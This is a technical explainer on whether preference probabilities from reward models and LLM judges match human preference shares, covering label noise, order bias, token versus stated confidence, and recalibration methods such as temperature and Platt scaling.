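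Bai and colleagues tested calibration on a held-out 35% of the comparisons. They grouped these by score gap and checked how often the crowdworker preferred the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than their score gaps implied.

Of these measurements, this one comes closest to testing preference shares, because its labels are individual human choices on the kind of text the model trained on. But the labelers were a narrow group, with about 20 crowdworkers producing roughly 80% of the data when the researchers began selecting workers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time, so a probability that is right for the crowdworkers could be quite wrong for the researchers.

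Bai and colleagues also excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. This removed near-ties from both the training and test data. A model trained on the filtered data would probably report probabilities too far from one half on near-ties, and this test couldn't have detected the error.

### Why label noise can improve calibration

Later measurements often use RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that each have an intended winner. They test whether responses given a 0.70 probability of winning are the intended winners 70% of the time, which is different from whether 70% of people prefer them.

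Using this benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the training labels more than halved ECE. If a fraction q of labels is flipped at random, the model learns a share of q + (1 − 2q)s instead of the true share s. The table shows the effect for q = 0.30.

| True share | Share in the flipped labels | Gap the model should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
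| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Flipping labels moves every share toward one half without changing their order. A model that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would pick the same winners as before, and its probabilities would never exceed 0.70. This would make a calibrated model underconfident, but it can help an overconfident one because the two errors partly cancel. The result is therefore best read as a sign that the original models were overconfident on RewardBench. As Shen and colleagues added noise, the predicted probabilities clustered around one half.

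Shen and colleagues ran the same test on four datasets, with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and call the reward models robust to noise. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. If a model with a peak accuracy of 70% kept only 79% of it, its accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 79% figure came from the public version of Anthropic's data, on which probabilities also moved toward one half fastest. Shen and colleagues suggest that those labels may have been noisier from the start.

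### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

*RewardUQ* also used UltraFeedback for training and RewardBench for testing, but obtained ECEs below 0.1 without adding any noise. It compares four methods that give each score a margin of error:

- an ensemble of small output networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of lightweight adapters that change the language model itself
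- repeated predictions from one model, with random parts switched off each time
- a linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of how far its weights could be off.

The margins of error turn a preference probability into a range. Suppose A scores 3.00 and B scores 2.15, each plus or minus 0.30. The gap is between 0.25 and 1.45, so the probability is between 0.56 and 0.81, with 0.70 as the best estimate. A wide range means the model has seen too little data to estimate precisely what share of people prefer A, while a narrow range around 0.70 means the model predicts with fairly high confidence that people disagree.

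Reward scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can make an ensemble's uncertainty look larger than it is. Two members can give every pair of responses the same score gap, and so make identical predictions, while differing by three points on every score. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps its ensembles' scores centered near zero.

All four methods were about equally well calibrated in models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The ECEs are low partly because the researchers considered only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on a validation set from UltraFeedback, though developers can select settings in the same way. It is unclear how much this selection helped, because the base models also differed from those of Shen and colleagues.

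The margins of error look even better calibrated, with errors below 0.01. This test is easier to pass because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted range, so a wide enough range always passes.

The effect of model size on calibration is unclear. The smaller models' probabilities clustered around one half, and their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident. But *RewardUQ* also attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to their greater overconfidence, which its ranking score penalizes.

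### Two open reward models before and after correction

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, needed realistic preference probabilities to study how to detect careless annotators. They compared the probabilities from two open reward models, with 7 and 27 billion parameters, against the labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork datasets. They recalibrated the probabilities with a simple method called histogram binning, sorting half of each dataset into 30 bins with equal numbers of examples and replacing each prediction with the fraction of labels in its bin that favored the first response.

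For both models, the corrected probabilities matched the labels in the other half of the data better than the raw ones did. Each bin held more than 1,000 pairs, so the correction contained little noise. Each model's developers probably included this dataset in its training data, so the raw curves may look different on new prompts.

After correction, most probabilities for PKU-SafeRLHF were close to one half, while those for Skywork were further from it. Liu and Wang's team attribute this to a difference in how clear the preferences are. But a calibrated model also outputs values near one half when it is bad at telling good responses from bad ones, so the PKU model could be worse at this. Repeated votes on the same pairs would show which explanation is right.

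In their model of careless annotators, an annotator judges a pair properly with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If η is 0.80 and careful annotators prefer response A 95% of the time, the labels favor A 86% of the time. A reward model that outputs 0.86 would then look perfectly calibrated, and no test on the same labels could recover the 95% figure.

### Does higher accuracy bring better calibration?

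Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the gap, so neither guarantees the other. In practice, more accurate models may still tend to be better calibrated. In an ICML 2026 paper, Thies and colleagues tested this on the Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench that asks a model to find the one correct response among four. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, which allows several correct answers.

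With four candidates, the Bradley-Terry formula generalizes to the Plackett-Luce model, which gives response i a probability of

exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

of being the best. For scores of 3.00, 2.15, 1.00 and 0, the top response gets 0.62. The study's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, as each score divided by the sum of the scores. If r there stands for scores that are already exponentiated, the two versions agree. Applied to raw scores, the printed version would make no sense. Subtracting 3 from all four scores should change nothing, but it would give the best response a probability of 0 and the worst a probability of 0.51.

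Thies and colleagues pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest this is because quality is more gradual in the first two categories, whereas one small slip can ruin a mathematical answer.

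Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Suppose two models both have an average confidence of 0.90, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%. The more accurate model is overconfident by 5 points instead of 20, although its confidence is no better a guide to its reliability. If most reward models are overconfident to a similar degree, the accurate ones will look better calibrated for this reason alone. In the label-noise experiment, however, lower accuracy came with a lower ECE.

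RewardBench 2 also can't test whether a model's probabilities match preference shares, because every question has one correct answer. Suppose 70% of people would choose the correct response to each question, and a model reports 0.70 for it every time. The benchmark would count the model as underconfident by 30 points, because that response is always correct. A developer who wants to train on preference shares should not choose a reward model by its ECE on this benchmark.

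### Outside the training distribution

The logistic loss constrains score gaps only on the kind of text annotators compared, so Bai and colleagues trust their probabilities only for responses that resemble the training data and have scores within the range they tested. Reinforcement learning tends to push scores out of that range because it trains the policy to produce higher-scoring responses.

To see what happens then, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave the policy's responses higher average scores than the other model did. Such errors can matter a lot, since overstating the gap between two responses' scores by one point turns an even match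 into a reported preference of 73%. The disagreement probably understates the problem, because two models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The preference model also made three confident mistakes on a separate set of comparisons that tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though it chose correctly on 86% of the set. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a long, polished answer with false numbers of electors. The model strongly preferred the false answer. Anthropic's researchers suspect it did so because they had written that answer themselves, while the model had trained only on text from language models.

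Another possible explanation is that many of the crowdworkers might have chosen the false answer too, since they did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The model's probability could then be a reasonable estimate of the share of crowdworkers who prefer an answer, but a poor guide to which answer is correct. More comparisons from the same crowdworkers would fix an error caused by unfamiliar text, but would reinforce an error that came from their own preferences.

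To handle unfamiliar text, Bai and colleagues kept collecting data. Over about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers access to newly trained policies, gathered 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons and updated the preference models roughly once a week. Developers can also use fresh comparisons like these to test calibration on the policy's current responses, if they set some aside before the next round of training.

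## Probabilities read from an LLM judge

Training on comparisons pushes a reward model's probabilities toward the preference rates in its data. A general language model used as a judge usually isn't trained to match those rates. Its developers trained it to write good responses, and any probability it gives about a pair of responses is a by-product. That probability also depends on how the developer extracts it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse.

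### Four ways to get a number

The most direct way is to ask for a one-letter verdict and look at the probabilities p_A and p_B that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. The preference probability is then

p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The division is necessary because other tokens get some probability, but it can hide that they get a large share. If "A" gets 0.57, "B" gets 0.03 and openings such as "Both" or "Neither" get the other 0.40, the formula still gives 0.95 for "A".

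Token probabilities measure how predictable the judge's next word is. A judge that almost always picks A gives "A" a probability near 1, whether 99% or 55% of people prefer A. That probability would equal the share of people who prefer A if the judge answered like a randomly chosen annotator, but training a chat model to give its best answer doesn't teach it to do that.

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini models stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't return them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and only for the top five tokens. Five tokens are enough for a choice between "A" and "B", but may leave out part of a distribution over many grades.

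The second method uses such a distribution. The judge grades each response separately, for example from 1 to 9, and the developer averages the possible grades, weighting each by its token probability. Suppose response A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while response B gets a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The responses tie if the developer uses only the most likely grade, which is 7 for both, but A's mean grade is 7.4 and B's is 7.1.

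The developer needs another formula to turn this into a preference probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests one that draws a grade for each response independently and computes how often A's is higher. In the example, A's grade is higher 36% of the time and the two are equal 58% of the time, so counting ties as half gives 0.65. But if the judge puts all its probability on an 8 for A and a 7 for B, the formula gives 1. The spread of grades reflects the judge's uncertainty about which grade to print, which isn't necessarily related to how many people would care about a one-point difference. A developer who has human votes can instead use them to fit a curve that converts score gaps to probabilities.

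A third option is to run the judge several times and count the verdicts. This requires setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the judge chooses each token, above zero. If the judge gives its verdict immediately, the vote share is only a noisy estimate of the token probability. With ten runs and a probability of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.14. The vote share also depends on the temperature, which has nothing to do with people's preferences. A verdict with a token probability of 0.70 gets, on average, 70% of the votes at a temperature of 1, 77% at 0.7 and 100% at 0.

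If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the vote share also reflects how often different lines of reasoning lead to each verdict. This makes it more informative, but ten runs are still closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people, because all the runs share the same training and therefore the same systematic errors.

Finally, the judge can write a probability as text. At a temperature of zero it writes the same number every time, so the number is the judge's stated estimate rather than a measure of randomness in its output. The main advantage is that the developer can ask for exactly the right quantity, such as the percentage of a particular population that would prefer A. In many prompts, however, the developer asks only how confident the judge is that A is "better", which leaves unclear what the probability should measure.

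Stated probabilities are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which most fell between 80% and 100% and most were multiples of 5. If a loss uses log odds, rounding matters most near 0% and 100%, where a small change in probability makes a large change in log odds. Going from 90% to 95% raises the log odds from 2.20 to 2.94, and a stated 100% has infinite log odds.

If token probabilities are available, a developer can get more fine-grained stated probabilities by averaging over the digits that the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a judge starts its answer with "8" with probability 0.6 and "9" with probability 0.4, and a zero follows either digit, the result is 84% instead of 80%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that, on classification tasks,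 this averaging separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain stated probabilities or token probabilities did.

### Which response comes first

A simple model of a judge's order bias adds a fixed bonus to the log odds of whichever response the judge reads first. The table shows the effect of a bonus of 1 on two judges, for a pair of responses where 70% of people prefer A.

| Judge's probability for A without order bias | A shown first | A shown second | Average of the log odds, as a probability |
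| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Order bias reverses the first judge's verdict when A comes second. As with a pairwise ranker, averaging over both orders removes this bias but not the overconfidence. The second judge's probability is therefore still 25 points too high. Averaging the probabilities themselves, which is more common, gives 0.66 and 0.93.

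An average near one half is also ambiguous. A judge that gives A 0.99 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second averages 0.50, and so does a judge that gives 0.50 in both orders. The first judge's verdict depends entirely on position, so its average is very weak evidence about whether people are divided. Developers should save the probability from each order as well as the average.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if the two orders are combined before or after taking a verdict. One method takes a verdict from each order and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. The other averages the token probabilities from both orders and takes one verdict from the average. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the first method gives a tie, while the second picks A with a probability of 0.60.

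They ran this test on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with several human votes per pair. With Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging the two probabilities first raised accuracy from 57% to 73% on RewardBench and from 58% to 78% on MT-Bench. So even when order bias flips the verdict, the two probabilities together often show which response is better.

However, converting that average into a hard verdict raised the mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50. Keeping the averaged probability gave an error of 0.222.

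### Why written reasoning makes the verdict token extreme

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The explanation then becomes part of the judge's input, so if it ends by praising response A, "A" is almost certain to be the next token.

Suppose 70% of the explanations that a judge might write favor A, and the judge follows its explanation 99% of the time. Over many runs, it picks A about 70% of the time. But in any one run, the token probability for A is either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which explanation the judge wrote. That probability misses the uncertainty over which explanation the judge will write, which the share of repeated runs that pick A can capture.

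Wang and colleagues measured this effect by rescaling the possible verdicts or grades to run from 0 to 1, then computing the standard deviation of the judge's distribution over them. The table gives the averages on MT-Bench.

| Judge and task | With a brief explanation first | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, picking a winner | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o, grading each response | 0.041 | 0.116 |
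| Llama-3.1-8B, picking a winner | 0.186 | 0.331 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grading each response | 0.068 | 0.093 |

A 70–30 split between two responses has a standard deviation of 0.46. If GPT-4o's standard deviation were the same on every pair, the 0.114 it has without an explanation would correspond to a probability of about 0.99 for the likelier response, and the 0.012 it has with one would correspond to more than 0.999. Skipping the explanation makes GPT-4o's token probabilities less extreme, but they are still much too extreme to match the share of people who prefer each response on pairs where people disagree.

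Explanations often reduced accuracy as well. When the judges graded responses and the researchers used the mean grade, accuracy was higher without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. The main exception was smaller models that had to pick a winner directly. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench. When GPT-4o picked winners, its squared error was always lowest without an explanation.

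These results come from short explanations, with one prompt per setting and models from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length before answering, and they didn't average over many reasoned runs. They also didn't train anything on the resulting probabilities.

Their best-supported recommendation is to use the mean of the judge's distribution instead of the mode, its most likely answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mostly because the mode produces many ties. When GPT-4o graded RewardBench responses from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, the most likely grades were equal on 17% of pairs. The correct response had the higher mean in 72% of those pairs.

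Using the mean grade instead of the mode also brought GPT-4o closer to human votes on MT-Bench, cutting its squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. Wang and colleagues measured this error against the average vote on each pair, which comes closer to testing preference shares than most of the evidence on LLM judges does. Part of the improvement comes from no longer reporting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't show that the new probabilities are well calibrated.

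### Token probabilities against stated ones

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) has the most direct comparison for pairs of chat responses. On 490 pairs, Landesberg read the judge's token probabilities for "A" and "B", and separately asked the judge for "the probability that Response A is better than Response B". The table shows how often A won in each probability bin.

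| Bin | Average token probability | A won | Average stated probability | A won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

Token probabilities differ from the win rate by 0.27 on average, and stated probabilities by 0.12. This difference would matter a lot in training, because a token probability of 0.98 sets a target score gap of 3.89, when a 61% win rate justifies only 0.45. In the top bin of stated probabilities, the target is 1.99 and the justified gap is 1.15.

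Landesberg weighted every bin equally in these averages, whereas an ordinary ECE weights each bin by the number of pairs in it. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ordinary ECE is probably above 0.27. For the stated probabilities, the ordinary ECE could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.23, because Landesberg doesn't report how many pairs each bin contained. The middle bins for token probabilities may be nearly empty, which could explain why A won more often at 0.31 than at 0.69.

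Stated probabilities also separated likely wins from likely losses better. A's win rate rose from 12% in the lowest bin to 76% in the highest for stated probabilities, compared with 31% to 61% for token probabilities. The two methods differ in resolution as well as calibration, so shrinking the token probabilities toward one half wouldn't close the gap.

Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the judge to deliberate about its uncertainty. But the prompt told the judge to give only a number, so any deliberation wouldn't appear in its output. Landesberg also doesn't say which model produced the results in this table. It probably wasn't GPT-5, the judge named for the main experiments, because GPT-5 doesn't return token probabilities.

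The biggest limitation is that the reference labels, which determine whether "A won", don't appear to be human votes. The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots, but Landesberg reused labels from an earlier project, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes that project's labels as quality scores from GPT-5. If the 490 pairs use the same labels, a 61% win rate means that GPT-5 gave A the higher score 61% of the time. In that case, the table is good evidence that the two kinds of probability can differ greatly, but it doesn't show how close either one is to the share of people who prefer A.

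### High correlation with weak choices

Landesberg's main experiment tested a different use of judges, best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It covered 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Across all the responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt captured only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random.

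For example, suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74 and the best pick gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score has to pick at random, so it captures none of the 0.16 improvement. Its scores can still correlate highly with the reference scores overall if it scores all responses low on hard prompts and high on easy ones.

Most of the agreement in the experiment was of this kind. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge used only about 20 different scores on its 0-to-100 scale and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at choosing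 between good ones.

Methods that train on preference probabilities compare responses to the same prompt, so a judge's correlation across prompts can be high even if it provides almost no useful signal for training. But Landesberg didn't train any models, so the effect on training is an inference.

Asking the judge to compare responses directly seemed to help a lot. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. But the same judge may not have produced both results. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0 as the judge throughout. Landesberg and Narayan, whose data the study reuses, say GPT-5 couldn't run at that temperature. They used GPT-5 for the reference labels and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

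A small pilot on 40 prompts also suggests this. GPT-5 achieved 80% of the possible improvement by grading responses separately, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% in the main experiment. If the original scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, some or all of the benefit of direct comparison may have come from switching to a stronger judge.

In that pilot, comparing every pair of responses captured 69% of the improvement, while grading them separately captured 80%. The same test with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts gave 12% and 26%, respectively. Direct comparison removes ties, but it isn't reliably better than separate grading.

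Repeated sampling can also break ties. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%, so most of the new score differences evidently carried little information about which response was best.

### Judging questions with a right answer

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence, vote shares and token probabilities for up to 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The vote shares came from ten runs at temperature 0.7. The table shows the ECE for nine of the judges, with a dash where the study gives no token-probability result.

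| Judge | Stated | Vote share | Token probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.31 | 0.15 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

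Stated confidence had a lower ECE than vote shares for nine of the 14 judges, and a lower ECE than token probabilities for six of the eight judges that had both measures. But stated confidence is often poorly calibrated too. GPT-4o's averaged about 89%, although it was right about half the time.

For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, vote shares and token probabilities have similar errors, as expected when the prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. Models that don't reason before answering give their verdict immediately, so the vote share across ten runs mostly reproduces the token probability. The low temperature makes the votes even more lopsided.

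Some of the errors look inflated. Mistral-Nemo's recorded accuracy was only 20% and GPT-4.1-nano's was 27%, while random guessing would get 50%. The scoring presumably counts something other than a wrong choice as an error, such as an unreadable answer or a verdict that changes with the order of the responses. When a judge's confidence comes from two token probabilities, its confidence in the response it prefers is at least 50%. A judge with a recorded accuracy of 28% would therefore look at least 22 points overconfident even if it gave both responses equal probability.

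As with RewardBench 2, the labels mark correctness, so these errors don't measure distance from preference shares.

### When stated probabilities do worse

Stated confidence had a higher ECE than vote shares for DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models trained on its outputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Nemo. Most of these models reason before they answer, so repeated runs can produce different arguments and the votes carry more information. But OpenAI's o3-mini also reasons first, and its stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than its vote share.

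Higher accuracy explains part of the difference. Taking a majority of ten votes raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 77% to 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 53%, which lowers ECE even if confidence stays the same. DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities are easier to compare with its stated confidence, because accuracy was about the same (78% with token probabilities). Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.12 for stated confidence.

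That result also shows that long reasoning evidently doesn't always push the verdict token's probability close to 1. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so DeepSeek-R1's average token probability for its chosen response was at most about 0.85.

Other research also finds cases where stated probabilities are worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, stated confidence is usually less accurate than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that which method is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

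Sometimes token probabilities and stated confidence are both poorly calibrated. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi et al., 2026) tested 12 open models on whether one thing directly causes another. Token probabilities were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. When a model mistook an indirect or reversed link for a direct cause, its stated confidence was at least 80% in more than four out of five cases. Agreement between answers to differently worded prompts was better calibrated on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

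Newer models still have this problem. Hsiao asked judges whether a text was faithful to its source and how confident they were, then computed ECE with equal numbers of examples in each bin. For the second column of results, Hsiao also warned the judges in the prompt that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before deciding.

| Judge | Basic prompt | With both instructions |
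| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The four newer models are no better calibrated than GPT-4o, which is from 2024. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, and arguing both sides barely changed ECE. The warning is easy to add and worth trying, but it gives the judge no information about the pair it is comparing. It could easily make calibration worse on a task where the judge is already underconfident.

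Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now the better choice for the newest models because it tracks human ratings more consistently than mean grades do on subjective criteria. The comparison was possible only with GPT models, every judge assessed one text at a time, and Hsiao didn't compare the calibration of the two methods. The result is a reason to test stated probabilities on pairs of texts, but it doesn't show that they match preference shares for those pairs.

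Any such test needs to use the same kinds of prompts as the training data. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked eight small open models for the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks ranging from mathematics to summarization. Brier scores for individual judges and tasks ranged from 0.125 to 0.875. Each test had only 24 answers, so some of that range is noise, but the mean was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.50.

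## Correcting the probabilities after the fact

A developer can improve a judge's probabilities without changing the judge. The developer uses pairs that people have labeled to fit a recalibration map, a function that converts the raw probability into a better calibrated one. In the running example, dividing the judge's logit by about 3.5 lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.70.

### Four maps

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T:

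q = σ(logit(p) / T),

where p is the raw probability and q the corrected one. A T above 1 moves probabilities toward one half, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 3.5, 0.95 becomes 0.70, 0.80 becomes 0.60 and 0.50 stays where it is. But 0.99 becomes 0.79, which is much too low if the judge reports 0.99 only when nearly everyone prefers A. A single T works only if the judge exaggerates all its log odds by about the same factor.

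Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several calibration methods on image and document classifiers and found that temperature scaling, which has a single parameter T, was often the most effective. Practitioners usually choose T by minimizing log loss on held-out labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions minimizing ECE instead, but that is risky for preference pairs, because a very large T can reduce ECE to zero by moving every probability to 0.50.

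Platt scaling adds an intercept. With z for the raw logit,

q = σ(a·z + b).

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T. The intercept b raises or lowers all the probabilities together. This helps when a model is overconfident in one direction and underconfident in the other, a case Flach describes in a calibration tutorial.

Histogram binning sorts the raw probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the fraction of labels in its bin that favor A. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits the bin edges to the data and keeps the corrected probability from falling as the raw one rises. If A wins 60% of the pairs with a raw probability of 0.80 but only 50% of an equal number at 0.90, isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both 0.55.

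More flexible maps need more labels. If a judge reports 0.95 on every pair and the true share is 0.70, an estimate of the temperature T from 100 single votes falls between 2.8 and 4.7 about two thirds of the time. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, recommends isotonic regression only above roughly 1,000 examples because it overfits small sets.

| Map | Rough number of labels | Error it can fix |
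| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 100 | Log odds too large or too small by a constant factor |
| Platt scaling | Somewhat more | The same, plus a constant lean toward one answer |
| Histogram binning | 100 per bin | Any error that depends only on the raw probability |
| Isotonic regression | 1,000 or more | Any distortion that keeps the order of the probabilities |

The labels must come from pairs that the model didn't train on. Otherwise, according to scikit-learn's documentation, the corrected probabilities will still be too close to 0 and 1.

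### Why the intercept disappears

Preference probabilities have a constraint that most classifiers lack, because the probabilities for A over B and for B over A have to add up to 1. Once the developer has averaged a judge's log odds over both orders, swapping the responses only changes the sign of z. The map then has to satisfy q(−z) = 1 − q(z). For Platt scaling, this means

σ(−a·z + b) = 1 − σ(a·z + b) = σ(−a·z − b),

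which holds only if b = 0. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, recommends this symmetric map, σ(βz), for the same reason. It works on score gaps as well as on log odds.

An intercept is useful if the judge reads each pair in only one order. The order-biased judge from the previous section added 1 to the log odds of whichever response came first, so its log odds for A were 3.94 when A came first and 1.94 when A came second. If z is the judge's log odds for the first response, a map with a slope of 0.29 and an intercept of −0.29 gives A a probability of 0.70 in both positions. This takes half as many judge calls as reading each pair in both orders, but it works only if the bonus is the same for every pair.

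The symmetric map is also safer when the data always list the winner first. Every label is then "A won", so Platt scaling can always lower its loss by raising the intercept b. A symmetric map gives the same fit whichever response the developer calls A. Binning and isotonic regression do so only if the data include each pair in both orders.

Sood fitted the symmetric map to a public sample of scores from the small model GPT-4.1-nano, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope was 4.26. When GPT-4.1-nano scores one response 0.20 higher than another, the fitted map therefore gives a 70% chance that GPT-5 also scores it higher. The fitted probabilities had a Brier score of 0.223, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50.

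### One slope per judge, tested on human votes

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, ran a larger test on real votes. Eight open-weight judges each assessed about 25,000 chatbot comparisons from LMArena 100K, a set of Chatbot Arena votes. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders. Kargi and Salinas converted the average grade difference s into a probability, σ(βs), with a separate slope β for each judge.

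The slopes ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. At a slope of 0.50, a one-point lead corresponds to a 62% chance of winning the vote, and a 70% chance requires a lead of 1.7 points. For the judge Qwen3-32B, the ECE was 0.14 with β set to 1 and 0.03 with β fitted. The researchers repeated this on a newer LMArena dataset and on ComparIA, a French-language dataset. The ECE was below 0.07 in 18 of the 22 combinations of judge and dataset. Because the labels are individual votes, this is some of the best evidence that a simple map can bring a judge's probabilities close to preference shares.

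Two of the four exceptions are the Qwen judges on the French data, with ECEs of 0.08 and 0.10. Their score gaps only weakly predicted how people voted, so the fitted slopes fell to 0.14 and 0.13. With slopes that low, even a three-point lead gives a probability of only 0.60. Qwen3-32B also reversed its choice on 47% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. A developer can check for such reversals without human labels.

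Gemma4-26B had an ECE of 0.09 on the newer LMArena data. The last exception, Qwen3.5-27B on the main dataset, had an ECE of 0.10 and looked overconfident by about 10 points in every bin. A maximum-likelihood slope can't leave a judge overconfident in every bin of the data it was fitted to, and Kargi and Salinas give two figures for how often this judge agreed with voters, 60.8% and 74.5%. So the check may have used different data from the fit.

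The researchers left out ties, about 40% of the votes, when fitting the slopes, so a probability of 0.70 is the share among people who picked a winner. If 40% of voters call a tie and each tie counts as half a win, that share falls to 0.62. The researchers also tried fitting with ties as half-wins, which shrank the slopes to about 56% of their original size and likewise turns 0.70 into 0.62. They preferred to leave ties out, partly because doing so gave more accurate chatbot ratings. The fit with half-wins is the right one for a developer whose training method counts ties that way.

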